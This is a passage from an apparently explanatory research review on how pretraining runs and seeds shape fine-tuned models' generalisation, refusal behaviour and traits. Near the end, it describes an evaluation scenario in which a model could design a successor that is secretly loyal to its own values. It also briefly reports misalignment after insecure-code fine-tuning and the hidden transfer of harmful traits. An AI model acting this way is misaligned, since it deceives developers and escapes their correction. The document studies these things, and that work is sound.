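One of the two teachers for the larger model scored only 0.30 after ordinary fine-tuning, no better than the weakest recipient. The researchers chose it as a teacher because it scored highest when they penalised changes to its representation. Copying its activations raised the weakest recipient's score to about 0.5, which again suggests that a base model can contain a useful representation that ordinary fine-tuning does not use.

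### Can one tell a good base in advance?

If the pretraining seed matters this much, developers would want to identify good base models before using compute on post-training. Yang and Park tested ten measures on the 278 city models, and none did this reliably. Models with lower pretraining loss tended to generalise better (r = −0.41), but only two of the 27 with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised best. Measures of the map's geometry barely predicted generalisation, with correlations of at most 0.16 in either direction. The best predictor was how well a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, could read the answer to a question from the new task before any fine-tuning. The 27 models that scored highest on this measure included only seven of the 15 best generalisers.

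A short trial of fine-tuning was more informative. Accuracy on familiar questions after the first 4 percent of fine-tuning ranked the models roughly by how well they would generalise. Penalising changes to the representation worked better still. Models with a poor representation then couldn't learn even the fine-tuning questions, because they could no longer reshape the representation to fit them. Accuracy on those questions separated the models that would generalise from the rest fairly cleanly.

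Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, found a much better predictor for a related question in eleven models with 2 to 27 billion weights. They taught each model invented relations built on ones it already knew. For instance, every place in Europe might get the label "crab", and the test was whether the model applied it to European places left out of the fine-tuning. The more easily a linear probe could read the original relation (here, the continent) from the model before fine-tuning, the better the model generalised. Within each model, the correlation across 70 relations was between 0.87 and 0.92. But this compares different pieces of knowledge in one model, and it may not identify the better of two seeds.

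*Before They Can Solve* (2026) describes probes that ranked three base models in the same order as their coding scores after identical fine-tuning. With three models, a random ordering would match those scores one time in six. The models also came from different developers or had different sizes, so they differed far more than two seeds of one recipe would. *No Second Run* (2026) reports that the benchmark scores of base models do not fully capture how well they will do after post-training.

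### Small models and one kind of task

The main causal results come from networks with under two million weights. Yang and Park say they do not know whether the lottery exists in large-scale pretraining. It might weaken at that scale. Gan and Isola, in *Neural Thickets*, found that weight settings that do well on a particular task are extremely rare near a small pretrained model but common near a large, well-trained one. If a large base model has many good solutions nearby, fine-tuning depends less on one lucky map.

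Park also found that training on more of the city tasks made the internal maps of different runs more alike. The 278 models, each trained on seven tasks, still varied widely, so similar-looking representations don't guarantee similar behaviour after fine-tuning. Generalisation also depends on the fine-tuning task. When Park introduced the Atlantic cities in fine-tuning, practice with them on the angle task improved the model's answers about them on every other task, while practice on the distance task improved none of the others.

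Other work suggests that the starting representation also matters outside maps. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) reports that models trained explicitly to track the state of a cube puzzle gained more from later reinforcement learning, especially on harder positions.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, studied checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo 3, an openly documented language model whose larger version has 32 billion weights. Scores on ordinary tests were stable across checkpoints, but after fine-tuning on insecure code, some checkpoints became more misaligned and others slightly safer. The researchers also gave the same mathematical training to checkpoints from 4.5 trillion and 4.9 trillion tokens into pretraining. The earlier one scored 36.3 percent on a set of hard science questions and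 the later one 29.8 percent. Both checkpoints came from a single run and were chosen for their contrasting behaviour, so the gap is not evidence of how much seeds differ. It shows that base models with the same data and similar loss can respond differently to the same fine-tuning, at a scale much closer to current systems. This result also differs from that of the city models, whose ranking was settled early.

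### What more fine-tuning seeds would have shown

Suppose a researcher had only one of the 278 city models and fine-tuned it 14 times to estimate how often the whole procedure gives a model that generalises. Across all 278, the rate is about 22 percent. But 78 percent of the bases are in the lowest group, and the two of these that Yang and Park fine-tuned repeatedly never generalised in 14 attempts. Another 5 percent are in the top two groups, and the two they tested generalised every time. The researcher would therefore usually report a rate of zero, and occasionally 100 percent.

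The other 17 percent of bases lie near the threshold, and for these the fine-tuning seed decides the outcome. Changing it moved the scores of the three that Yang and Park tested by 0.17 to 0.21, enough to take each from failure to clear success. A few bases in the lowest group probably belong here too, since a single fine-tuning run determined each base's group. A mixture of outcomes across fine-tuning seeds is a sign that a base is near the threshold. The mixture is a fair estimate of the rate for that base, but not for the whole procedure.

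Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, found a weaker version of the same pattern in post-trained language models. Duan compared 18 reinforcement-learning and similar runs, most of them by different research groups, on two base models with 1.5 billion weights, and measured how much each run improved the model on competition mathematics problems that its base rarely solved. Averaged over several runs, the gains on each problem were highly repeatable for a given base, even though the groups had used different data and algorithms. The correlation between the two bases' gains, however, was only 0.25. Individual runs were much noisier, and the shared pattern accounted for only 28 to 36 percent of the variance in one run's gains. The two bases also had quite different training histories, so changing only the pretraining seed might have less effect than changing the base did.

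Yang and Park's paper shows how easily one can overcount fine-tuning runs. They pretrained some models with the two groups of cities kept apart and added data connecting the groups only afterwards. None of the 25 fine-tuned models generalised, and Yang and Park conclude with 95 percent confidence that the true rate of generalisation is below 11 percent. But the 25 models came from five bases, each fine-tuned with five seeds. If the base alone decided the outcome, there would be only five independent results, and the same calculation would give an upper limit of 45 percent.

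## Does refusal behaviour follow the pretraining run or the post-training seed?

In Yang and Park's small world of cities, the pretraining seed mostly determined how a fine-tuned model generalised. Chang and colleagues studied the refusal of harmful requests, which is closer to what developers of real assistants care about. Which requests a model refused depended heavily on its pretraining run and hardly at all on its post-training seed. Its overall refusal rate depended on both, and on the data recipe.

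### One hundred and fifty models

The base models came from DataDecide, a public collection from the research institute Ai2. Ai2 pretrained one network design on 25 data recipes, which differ in the text they draw on and how they filter and mix it. It used three seeds per recipe, producing 75 base models with 1 billion weights each. The seed set both the initial weights and the data order.

Chang and colleagues post-trained every base model with two different seeds, to get 150 models. They first trained the models to imitate example conversations, about one in eight of which came from safety data sets. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable. They left out the reinforcement learning that follows in the recipe they copied, so their post-training seed controlled only the order of the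 examples. These results therefore can't show how much random variation reinforcement learning would add.

Repeating the pretraining of one such model took about 745 GPU-hours, while post-training it took about 30. The study could include 75 pretraining runs only because Ai2 had already paid for them.

Each model answered the same 3,212 harmful requests 20 times, all worded to make refusal less likely. Another AI model judged whether each answer was a refusal. The researchers call a model's list of refusal rates, one for each request, its profile. They compared pairs of models by calculating the correlation between their profiles.

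### Correcting for sampling noise

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a refusal rate. A model that refuses a request half of the time will usually refuse somewhere between 6 and 14 times in 20. Even two identical models would therefore have slightly different profiles and a correlation below 1. The researchers removed this effect with a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

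corrected correlation = r / √(R_A × R_B)

Here r is the measured correlation between models A and B. R_A is the reliability of A's profile, meaning the expected correlation between it and a second profile made from 20 new answers by the same model. R_B is the same for B.

Nobody has to collect the second set of answers. The researchers split each model's 20 answers into the odd-numbered and the even-numbered ones and calculated the correlation, h, between the two half-profiles. Each half has only ten answers per request and is noisier than the full profile, so they adjusted h upwards:

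R = 2h / (1 + h)

If h is 0.89, for example, R is 0.94. Reliabilities were around 0.94 for the twelve models trained with the main data recipe, which had four post-training seeds per base model instead of two. Among these models, the correction raised the average measured correlation from 0.930 to 0.984 for pairs with the same base model and from 0.767 to 0.811 for pairs with different base models.

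A later test suggests that the correction works. The researchers post-trained the same twelve models again with the same seeds, changing only how the processors divided the work. Each new model should behave almost identically to the original. The measured correlation between the two averaged 0.945, which the correction raised to 0.9999.

### Which requests a model refuses

Across all 25 recipes, two models with the same base and different post-training seeds had a corrected correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 if the pretraining seed also differed, and to 0.779 if the data recipe differed as well. The order was the same in every recipe. Among individual pairs, the lowest correlation for a shared base was 0.966 and the highest for different pretraining seeds on one recipe was 0.857, so the two groups did not overlap.

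These correlations can be turned into a rough between-base share. Suppose each profile is the sum of a part that all models of a recipe have in common, a part from the base model and a part from post-training. Models with different bases share only the first part, which accounts for 0.811 of the variance. Models with the same base share the first two, which account for 0.984. The base model's own part is then 0.173 and the post-training seed's is 0.016, so

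between-base share = 0.173 / (0.173 + 0.016) = 0.92.

By the formula for effective sample size, post-training one base model any number of times would provide no more evidence than 1.1 independent runs of the whole procedure.

Some requests are easier to refuse than others for any model, which may explain part of the 0.811 correlation. Part of the test set reused the same requests and wordings in different combinations, so the researchers could estimate the effects of request and wording for each model and subtract them. In what remained, the correlation was still 0.946 between models with the same base, but fell to 0.421 between models with different pretraining seeds.

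Profiles were distinctive enough to identify a model's pretraining run. For each of the 75 runs, the researchers took the model from one post-training seed and looked for the closest profile among the 75 models from the other seed. The closest profile came from the same run every time, and 98 percent of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen requests. They could identify the data recipe of a base model they had not used as a reference in only 24 of 50 attempts.

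The gap between sharing a base and sharing only a recipe also appeared in smaller models, which the researchers tested on the main recipe.

| Models | Same base, new post-training seed | New pretraining seed, same recipe | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, all 25 recipes | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.173 | 0.167 to 0.179 |
| 1B, main recipe | 0.985 | 0.814 | 0.171 | 0.160 to 0.183 |
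| 300M, main recipe | 0.981 | 0.770 | 0.211 | 0.198 to 0.224 |
| 150M, main recipe | 0.988 | 0.784 | 0.204 | 0.189 to 0.218 |

The gap grows from 0.064 at 150M to 0.165 at 1B when measured by harmful answers, although it seems to shrink in the table, which counts failures to refuse. The 150M models refused so rarely that there was probably little room for variation.

The choice of safety data barely changed the gap. It was 0.175 with the original 110,800 safety examples in the first stage of post-training, and 0.178 when the researchers replaced them with the same number from other public data sets.

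The AI judge could have exaggerated the gap. Models with the same base often write nearly identical answers, so the judge would repeat its mistakes on both and make them look more alike. It did make many mistakes, mostly by counting refusals as compliance. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53 percent, which a check against human labels lowered to 28 percent. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written them. By their labels, the correlation between models with the same base was 0.156 higher than between models with different bases (interval 0.036 to 0.294). The judge's labels for the same answers gave a difference of 0.203, so the judge may have inflated the gap somewhat, but it doesn't account for all of it.

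The small effect of the data recipe is harder to interpret. All 25 recipes come from five families of mostly web text, and every model had the same post-training, so more varied data might have a larger effect. One recipe kept only the 3 percent of documents that a classifier rated most educational. Its models had an average correlation of 0.647 with models from other recipes, well below the averages for the other recipes.

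### How often a model refuses

A correlation between profiles ignores the overall level of refusal. If one model refuses every request 5 percentage points more often than another, their profiles still have a correlation of exactly 1. Chang and colleagues therefore also compared the models' average refusal rates, after correcting for the judge's errors. The data recipe accounted for 49 percent of the variance in these rates, the base model within its recipe for 32 percent and the post-training seed for 19 percent.

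The recipe had little effect on which requests a model refuses, but it may have the largest effect on how often the model refuses. One explanation would be that a different recipe mostly raises or lowers refusal rates for all kinds of requests, while a new pretraining run on the same recipe mostly changes which requests the model refuses.

These shares are uncertain, with 95 percent intervals of 12 to 70 percent for the recipe, 16 to 59 percent for the base model and 11 to 37 percent for the post-training seed. The researchers do not claim that the base model matters more than the post-training seed for the overall rate, because the interval for the difference between their variances includes zero. The shares also change with the judge and the kind of request.

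| Measure of refusal | Data recipe | Base model | Post-training seed | Between-base share, recipe fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, corrected for judge errors | 49% | 32% | 19% | 63% |
| Main test, second AI judge | 23% | 49% | 28% | 64% |
| Plainly worded harmful requests | 62% | 29% | 9% | 76% |
| Harmless requests | 12% | 72% | 16% | 82% |

The last column is the one to compare with earlier experiments, since a developer has usually chosen a recipe before asking how much chance affects the result. With the recipe fixed, the base model's share is 32/(32 + 19), or about 63 percent, with a standard 95 percent interval of about 45 to 76 percent. This share is more stable than the other numbers in the table because it doesn't depend on how much the recipes differ.

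In the same 150 models, the between-base share is about 0.92 for the pattern of refusals and about 0.63 for the average rate. A side test on another base model, OLMo 2 1B, shows how the two shares can differ. Changing only the seed of the preference stage moved refusal rates by 2.8 to 7.6 points, depending on the set of requests, but the corrected correlations between the models' profiles stayed between 0.981 and 0.989.

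Extra pretraining runs improve an estimate of a recipe's average refusal rate more than extra post-training seeds do. An estimate from one model has a standard error of 3.4 points. Four post-trainings of one base reduce it to 2.9, two bases post-trained once each to 2.4, and three bases to 2.0. Unlimited post-trainings of a single base would leave it at about 2.7. The differences between recipes are similar in size to the single-model error, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Comparing two recipes using one model from each would give the wrong order 23 percent of the time, judged against the averages of all six models per recipe.

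Other researchers have found that the average rate varies with the fine-tuning seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small assistants, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on general question-and-answer data without safety-related questions. They repeated each fine-tuning with five seeds and measured how many of 440 unsafe requests the models fulfilled. Every fine-tuning made the models more harmful on average, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fulfilled 73 or 82 percent of the requests, depending only on the seed.

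Some of that nine-point gap is probably luck. With 440 requests, random variation in the answers alone could give a score a standard error of up to 2 points, and this was the widest gap among dozens of combinations of model, data, training length and sampling setting. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds on each of three versions of a refusal-training recipe in a larger model, Qwen3-8B. The largest gap between seeds was 2.3 points in the rate of unsafe answers and 8.0 points in the rate of wrongly refusing harmless requests.

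Neither experiment repeated the pretraining, so neither can estimate how much of the variation comes from differences between pretraining runs. Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness rose with every fine-tuning seed, so fine-tuning each model only once would have given them the right direction of change, but perhaps a poor estimate of its size.

### Same seed, different run

The experiments so far treat a new pretraining seed as a new draw from the procedure. A particular seed might lead to a particular kind of model, or a new seed might just be one way of getting a different run. To tell these apart, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the main recipe's base models twice more from its original seed. The reruns had the same initial weights and data order as the original, so only rounding, hardware and software could make them differ from it.

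That was enough to produce nearly unrelated weights. In a short test with three runs from the same seed, almost all of the network's weight blocks differed by a few parts in a million after the first training step. After 100 steps the difference was about 2 percent. At the end of full pretraining, the first rerun and the original were 94 percent as far apart as two runs with different seeds. Both reruns had a final loss within the normal range for the recipe, so the difference could not be detected from the loss.

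The researchers post-trained each rerun with four seeds and compared the refusal profiles. The average corrected correlation was 0.844 (interval 0.835 to 0.853) for models from the same seed but different runs, 0.814 for models from different seeds, and 0.985 for models from the same run. Sharing a seed therefore raised the correlation only about 18 percent as much as sharing a run did.

Even 18 percent may be too high. The first rerun's models had a correlation of 0.828 with models from the recipe's other two seeds, only 0.011 lower than with the original. On harmless requests, models from the same seed agreed less than models from different seeds, 0.819 against 0.851. All of this comes from repeating one seed, and repeating a different one might have reproduced the original more or less closely. The intervals reflect only the choice of requests.

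The two reruns, which used the same hardware and software, had a correlation of 0.851 with each other, compared with 0.839 between the first rerun and the original. The interval for the difference between these correlations includes zero. Different hardware and software may still have contributed, along with rounding, to the differences between the original and the reruns.

Two partial reruns then separated the effects of initial weights and data order. One used the first base model's initial weights and the second's data order, and the other did the reverse.

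| What two models from different runs share | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the initial weights | 0.822 |
| Only the data order | 0.822 |
| Neither | 0.823 |

Neither part had a detectable effect, which fits Yang and Park's finding that reusing a seed's initial weights or data order in new combinations did not reproduce its score. The test could easily have missed a modest effect, though. It involved only four base models, and the standard errors for the differences, estimated by leaving out one model at a time, are about 0.04 to 0.05.

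Post-training was much more repeatable. When the researchers post-trained the same base twice with the same seed, the two models' weights differed about a quarter as much as when they changed the seed, and their refusal profiles were indistinguishable after the noise correction. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that networks are most sensitive to small changes early in training, because post-training starts after that early period.

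### What "sampling seeds" means

On real hardware, one pretraining seed can lead to many base models, and the spread among them seems to be nearly as wide as the spread across seeds. The probability p(b) that pretraining produces base model b is therefore a probability over runs rather than over seeds. The two would be equivalent if computers were fully deterministic, because each seed would then lead to exactly one base model.

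If pretraining from seed 7 gives a base model that refuses reliably after post-training, pretraining again from seed 7 will probably give a model about as different from the first as seed 8 would. The developer therefore has to keep the weights, and other researchers who want to study that particular model need them too, because the seed and the data are not enough to rebuild it.

For estimating p(m), the probability that the whole procedure ends with mechanism m, two runs from the same seed are almost as useful as two runs from different seeds, so what matters is the number of pretraining runs. Using a new seed each time is still sensible, because it guarantees different starting points and takes no extra compute. But a result such as "3 of 25 seeds" means 3 of 25 runs, and there is no reason to expect the same three seeds to stand out if the experiment were repeated.

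Fully deterministic software would make a run repeatable but not necessarily make the seed informative. If large language models are as sensitive as Kwok and colleagues' networks, a given seed would reliably produce one result, but another trivial change, such as using a different number of processors, would produce a different result with the same seed.

The profiles record only refusals, but Chang and colleagues also looked inside the main recipe's models to see whether models from different runs refuse in different ways. For each model, they found a direction in its activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and measured how far each request lay along it. They then changed this value for each request to match, after rescaling, the value in a model from another pretraining run. This raised the agreement between the two models' profiles about halfway from the usual level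 for different runs to the level for models with the same base, so in this recipe one internal quantity can account for about half of the difference between runs. The result doesn't show whether the models learned different mechanisms or the same mechanism with different thresholds for what counts as harmful.

### The last one percent of pretraining

Models that differ in only a small part of their pretraining can still respond differently to post-training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B saved 49 billion tokens into pretraining and continued it in six branches. Each branch trained on 500 million more tokens, about 1 percent of the earlier total, from a different source. One branch trained on ordinary web text, for instance, and another on safety text that described harmful scenarios and criticised unsafe responses to them.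 All six then had identical post-training.

After the first stage, in which the models imitated example conversations, the branches were almost indistinguishable, with the web and safety branches differing by about one point on refusal, general ability and instruction following. The second stage, preference training on 60,000 pairs of answers chosen for general helpfulness, removed much of the refusal that the first stage had taught. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the web branch but only 24.0 in the safety branch. Mathematical text and a second kind of web text did not limit this drop, and synthetic educational text limited it on some tests.

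The same happened with reinforcement learning on a skill unrelated to refusal. Lu and colleagues rewarded the web and safety branches for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and both reached about 59 percent accuracy. Refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 points in the safety branch.

When a model received both safety text and neutral web text, the safety text protected refusal only if it came last. The protected models also refused more harmless requests, so they were not simply better at recognising harm.

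The differences here come from the data, so they are better evidence about recipes than about chance. They fit Chang and colleagues' finding that the recipe matters for how often a model refuses, which is what Lu and colleagues measured. Lu and colleagues' three seeds varied only the post-training and the evaluation, so the small spread they report, 0.9 points on a protection of 8.2, doesn't include any random variation from the final stretch of pretraining. That variation is probably small, since the branches split from an already trained model and the neutral texts gave similar results. The web and safety branches also differed in the same direction in a repeat on Pythia-1B, with losses of 25.3 and 10.5 points, although those two branches started from different refusal rates.

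The protection faded as the final stretch became a smaller share of pretraining. It was 9.1 points (on a slightly different set of test requests) when the branches split after 49 billion tokens, 3.0 points after 504 billion, with a standard deviation of 4.5 across seeds, and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. For a model pretrained on trillions of tokens, 500 million unusual ones at the end would probably make little difference to refusal. Nobody has tested a final stretch of 1 percent, which would be tens of billions of tokens.

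## Do pretraining runs become more alike in larger models?

The experiments described so far repeated pretraining only for models with about a billion weights or fewer. Frontier models are far larger, and there is good reason to expect their pretraining runs on the same data to differ less. Pretraining moves a model's probabilities towards the frequencies with which each token follows each context in the training text. Two models that matched those frequencies perfectly would make identical predictions, whatever their seeds, and larger models come closer to matching them. Fine-tuning one base model many times would show which mechanisms training produces nearly as well as repeating pretraining too, if the similarity between runs extended to every property of the base model that affects fine-tuning.

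### Equal scores, different answers

The *PolyPythias* suite has ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run trained for 143,000 steps on the same 300 billion tokens of English text, but with different initial weights and a different arrangement of the text. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds at every size, except for two runs at the largest. Simple classifiers also recovered grammatical and topical information from the models' internal representations about equally well for every seed.

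The models agreed much less on individual questions. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the fact that two models guessing at random will sometimes pick the same answer:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of questions on which the two models give the same answer, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. With four equally popular options, p_e is 0.25, so two models that agree on 62.5 percent of the questions have a kappa of 0.5. They can still have the same overall score if their differences on individual questions cancel out, as with the copies of BERT-large.

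Kappa between a run and the run with seed 0 peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 steps, perhaps because the models all began by choosing the same wrong answers. It then stayed near 0.5 from about step 10,000 to the end of training. Over the same period, each run's answers grew steadily closer to its own final ones, so the runs were settling on different answers. Some of this disagreement probably comes from questions that such small models can only guess at, so it could shrink in models that know more.

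The two exceptions were the runs with seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million weights. Their accuracy fell well outside the range of the other eight, and their training loss had spikes. None of the 40 smaller runs behaved like this. Two runs are too few to show that instability grows with size, but they don't support the idea that larger runs are more alike. A developer would notice a loss spike and could go back to an earlier checkpoint, so this sort of outlier matters less here than a run that looks normal but generalises differently. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, the fine-tuning test on these models also gave a wider range of scores at 410 million weights than at 160 million.

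### Moving apart and coming back together

A tiny shift in probabilities can change a multiple-choice answer, so agreement on answers is a crude measure. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities themselves, using five of the ten Pythia seeds at each size. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

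KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) × log(p(s) / q(s)), summed over every possible next token s.

The KL divergence of one model's predictions from another's is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. If the first model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the second gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51 (with natural logarithms). Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of seeds and over the contexts of 4,662 tokens that the models had not trained on.

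The runs went through four phases. Until about step 16 they barely changed, and all gave every token nearly the same probability. Between steps 16 and 256 they quickly became more alike, as they all learned how common each token is regardless of context. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they diverged sharply, as each began to use context in its own way. After that they slowly became more alike again, starting at about the time the models became better at using earlier parts of a text to predict later ones.

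The loss fell throughout, so during the third phase the runs got better at predicting the training text while becoming less alike. This is possible because at step 256 they were alike only in making the same crude predictions, which they could then improve in different ways.

Runs of the larger models converged again faster in the last phase, while runs of the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. This is the most direct evidence that size makes runs more alike. It may understate the effect, because the five seeds included seed 3, one of the two unstable runs at 410 million weights. But the trend covers only five sizes, none above 410 million weights, so we can't infer from it how far the convergence would go.

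The convergence was also uneven. Runs came to agree closely on frequent tokens, which have the most weight in the average loss, and on function words like "the". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and they ended up further apart on rare tokens than they were before training.

### Seed variation from 300 million to 7 billion weights

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that the loss of models with 300 million weights varied by only about 0.008 between seeds. But the models had not all learned the same things. Averaging the predictions of three of them gave a lower loss than the researchers' estimate for a single model of unlimited size, whereas averaging identical models would not have changed the loss. However, they trained on only 200 million tokens, repeated many times, and the benefit of averaging could be smaller when a model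 sees far more text about once.

Benchmark scores vary more than the loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy among eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion weights, even when only the initial weights changed. Two measures were fairly stable: perplexity, which is calculated from the loss, and HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a short passage continues.

Some of this variation is temporary. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained ten billion-weight models with different initial weights and ten more with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between seeds also tended to vary more between the last few checkpoints of a single run (R² = 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order). On one set of science questions, scores moved within a range of 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints. Much of the gap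 between two seeds may therefore be the same kind of fluctuation that a single run shows between checkpoints. However, short tests give noisy scores both between seeds and between checkpoints, which could produce part of the correlation.

In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) repeated one configuration with 3 billion weights using three seeds. The runs' average scores were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, but their scores on a grammar test differed by 1.6 points. They ran each model with 7 billion weights only once.

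In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights at Meta, each on 210 billion tokens. They changed only the initial weights and kept the data order fixed. The table compares the spread of the models' scores with the largest spread that chance could produce if every model answered every question independently. That limit follows from the paper's confidence intervals. Both spreads are averages over 21 checkpoints.

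| Test | Average score at the end | Standard deviation between seeds | Limit for luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 42.7 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 29.1 | 0.87 | 0.55 |

On HellaSwag the spread was less than half the limit, as one would expect if the ten models mostly got the same questions right. On BIG-Bench Hard it was well above the limit, so the runs must have differed systematically, perhaps because some handled a whole type of puzzle better than others. TriviaQA probably shows a milder systematic difference, since luck alone produces a spread as large as the limit only if all the questions are equally hard. All of these differences are below one point, so a developer comparing scores could ignore them. But even at this size, runs on the same data in the same order were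 most alike on the test closest to ordinary text prediction. Madaan and colleagues also followed three benchmarks through training, and the spread between seeds stayed about the same while scores improved.

### Traces of the individual run

Researchers can also tell runs apart without a difference in scores. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained models on exactly the same data and could still identify which one had written a given text, sometimes when the models differed only in their seed.

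The initial weights are one source of such fingerprints. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave sequences of random tokens to untrained networks and recorded the most probable next token for each sequence. In an unbiased network, these predictions would be spread evenly over the roughly 50,000 possible tokens. In a network with 1.2 billion weights, one token was the top prediction for 6 percent of the sequences. With another seed, a different token was the most common prediction, at 10 percent.

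The bias comes from the network's design. Some layers let positive numbers through and suppress negative ones, which makes the internal representations of unrelated inputs point partly in the same direction. Other layers average over the tokens in a sequence, which strengthens whatever the tokens have in common. In a simplified two-layer version, the similarity between unrelated sequences was 0.31 after the first layer and 0.98 after the second, where 1 means the same direction. The random initial weights determine that direction, and therefore which token the network favours.

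*SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed using these biases to identify models. The method looks for internal dimensions that two models both favour on random input, then tests whether their values on those dimensions rise and fall together. Li and colleagues applied it to four small networks trained on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order from different initial weights. Each trained network matched its own initial weights, and none of the mismatched pairs passed the test.

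The method also linked five fine-tuned models, including one trained on another 500 billion tokens, to their common base, Llama-2-7B. Because the comparison used the finished base model, it shows that fine-tuned models keep traces of their base, but it doesn't show whether a model with 7 billion weights keeps traces of its initial weights.

A trace can identify a run without affecting anything people care about. The correlations with the initial weights were weak. Chang and colleagues also found that two runs sharing only their initial weights were no more alike in what they refused than two runs sharing nothing.

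Some evidence suggests that runs also have similar internal structure. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports how similar each layer of a model was to every other layer, for runs with three different seeds. These patterns of similarity had a correlation above 0.99 between seeds, so the runs divided their processing among layers in much the same way. They could still represent particular facts or concepts differently.

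Another form of evidence comes from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a teacher model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, generated sequences of numbers, and a student model fine-tuned on those numbers acquired the trait. Harmful behaviour also transferred this way. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

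Cloud and colleagues write in their summary that a teacher model can pass a trait to a student through numbers only when the two share a base model. If so, the numbers carry information that depends on details of the base, and a model from another base can't pick it up. But the mechanism is unclear, and the condition may not be strict. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports, with some caveats, that positive sentiment about New York City or Ronald Reagan passed between model families through normal-looking text rather than numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones.

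Even if the condition holds, it is only indirect evidence about seeds, because models from different families also differ in design and training data. A better test would try to pass a trait between two base models that differ only in their pretraining run, and the Pythia models would be suitable for it.

### Why similar averages allow different behaviour

The loss is an average over tokens, so it does little to constrain how a model behaves in rare contexts. Suppose one token in 10,000 comes in a certain kind of unusual context, and one run gives the correct token a tenth of the probability that another run does. Its loss on each such token is higher by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3, but its average loss is only 0.00023 higher, which is about 35 times smaller than the variation between seeds that Kim and colleagues measured. A developer could not detect this difference from the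 loss, and training would do little to remove it.

Larger models trained on more text should agree over a wider range of contexts, including many that are rare in current training text. But the loss doesn't directly favour any way of extending what a model has learned to contexts that never appear in its training text. Runs could still agree there if the networks' design biases them all toward the same extension, as with the networks that always classified by colour rather than shape. They could also disagree, as the small networks that labelled parentheses did. Size might strengthen a shared bias, but convergence on ordinary text is not evidence that it does.

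Fine-tuning can also bring out differences that ordinary text does not, as it did in Yang and Park's city models. Finding out whether large base models differ in this way requires fine-tuning several of them and testing the fine-tuned models on unfamiliar inputs.

In published work, the largest models used to compare fine-tunes of the same base with fine-tunes of different bases appear to be those of Chang and colleagues, with a billion weights. The gap in refusal patterns between the two groups showed no steady trend from 150 million weights upwards. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested their repeated pretraining runs at 3 billion weights only as base models, and so did Madaan and colleagues at 7 billion. According to *PolyPythias*, Meta has not released the checkpoints of the ten 7-billion-weight models, so outsiders can't fine-tune them.

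Anyone who has the weights of the 7-billion-weight models could fine-tune them with little extra compute. If compute grows in proportion to the number of weights and the number of tokens, each 7-billion-weight run took about 15 times as much as one of the billion-weight runs, or roughly 11,000 GPU-hours. Post-training like Chang and colleagues' would add about 2 percent to that.

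## At which stage of training are a model's goals set?

The stage of training worth repeating with different seeds depends on which one sets a model's goals. Nobody can yet read goals directly from a trained network, so the evidence for each stage comes from behaviour that is easier to measure, such as a model's choices in invented dilemmas or how often it cheats on programming tasks.

### Text about AI in the pretraining data

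Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of pretraining in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs in these documents acted badly for one model and well for the other.

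The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions that describe a situation and offer two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions but not in the other 1,503.

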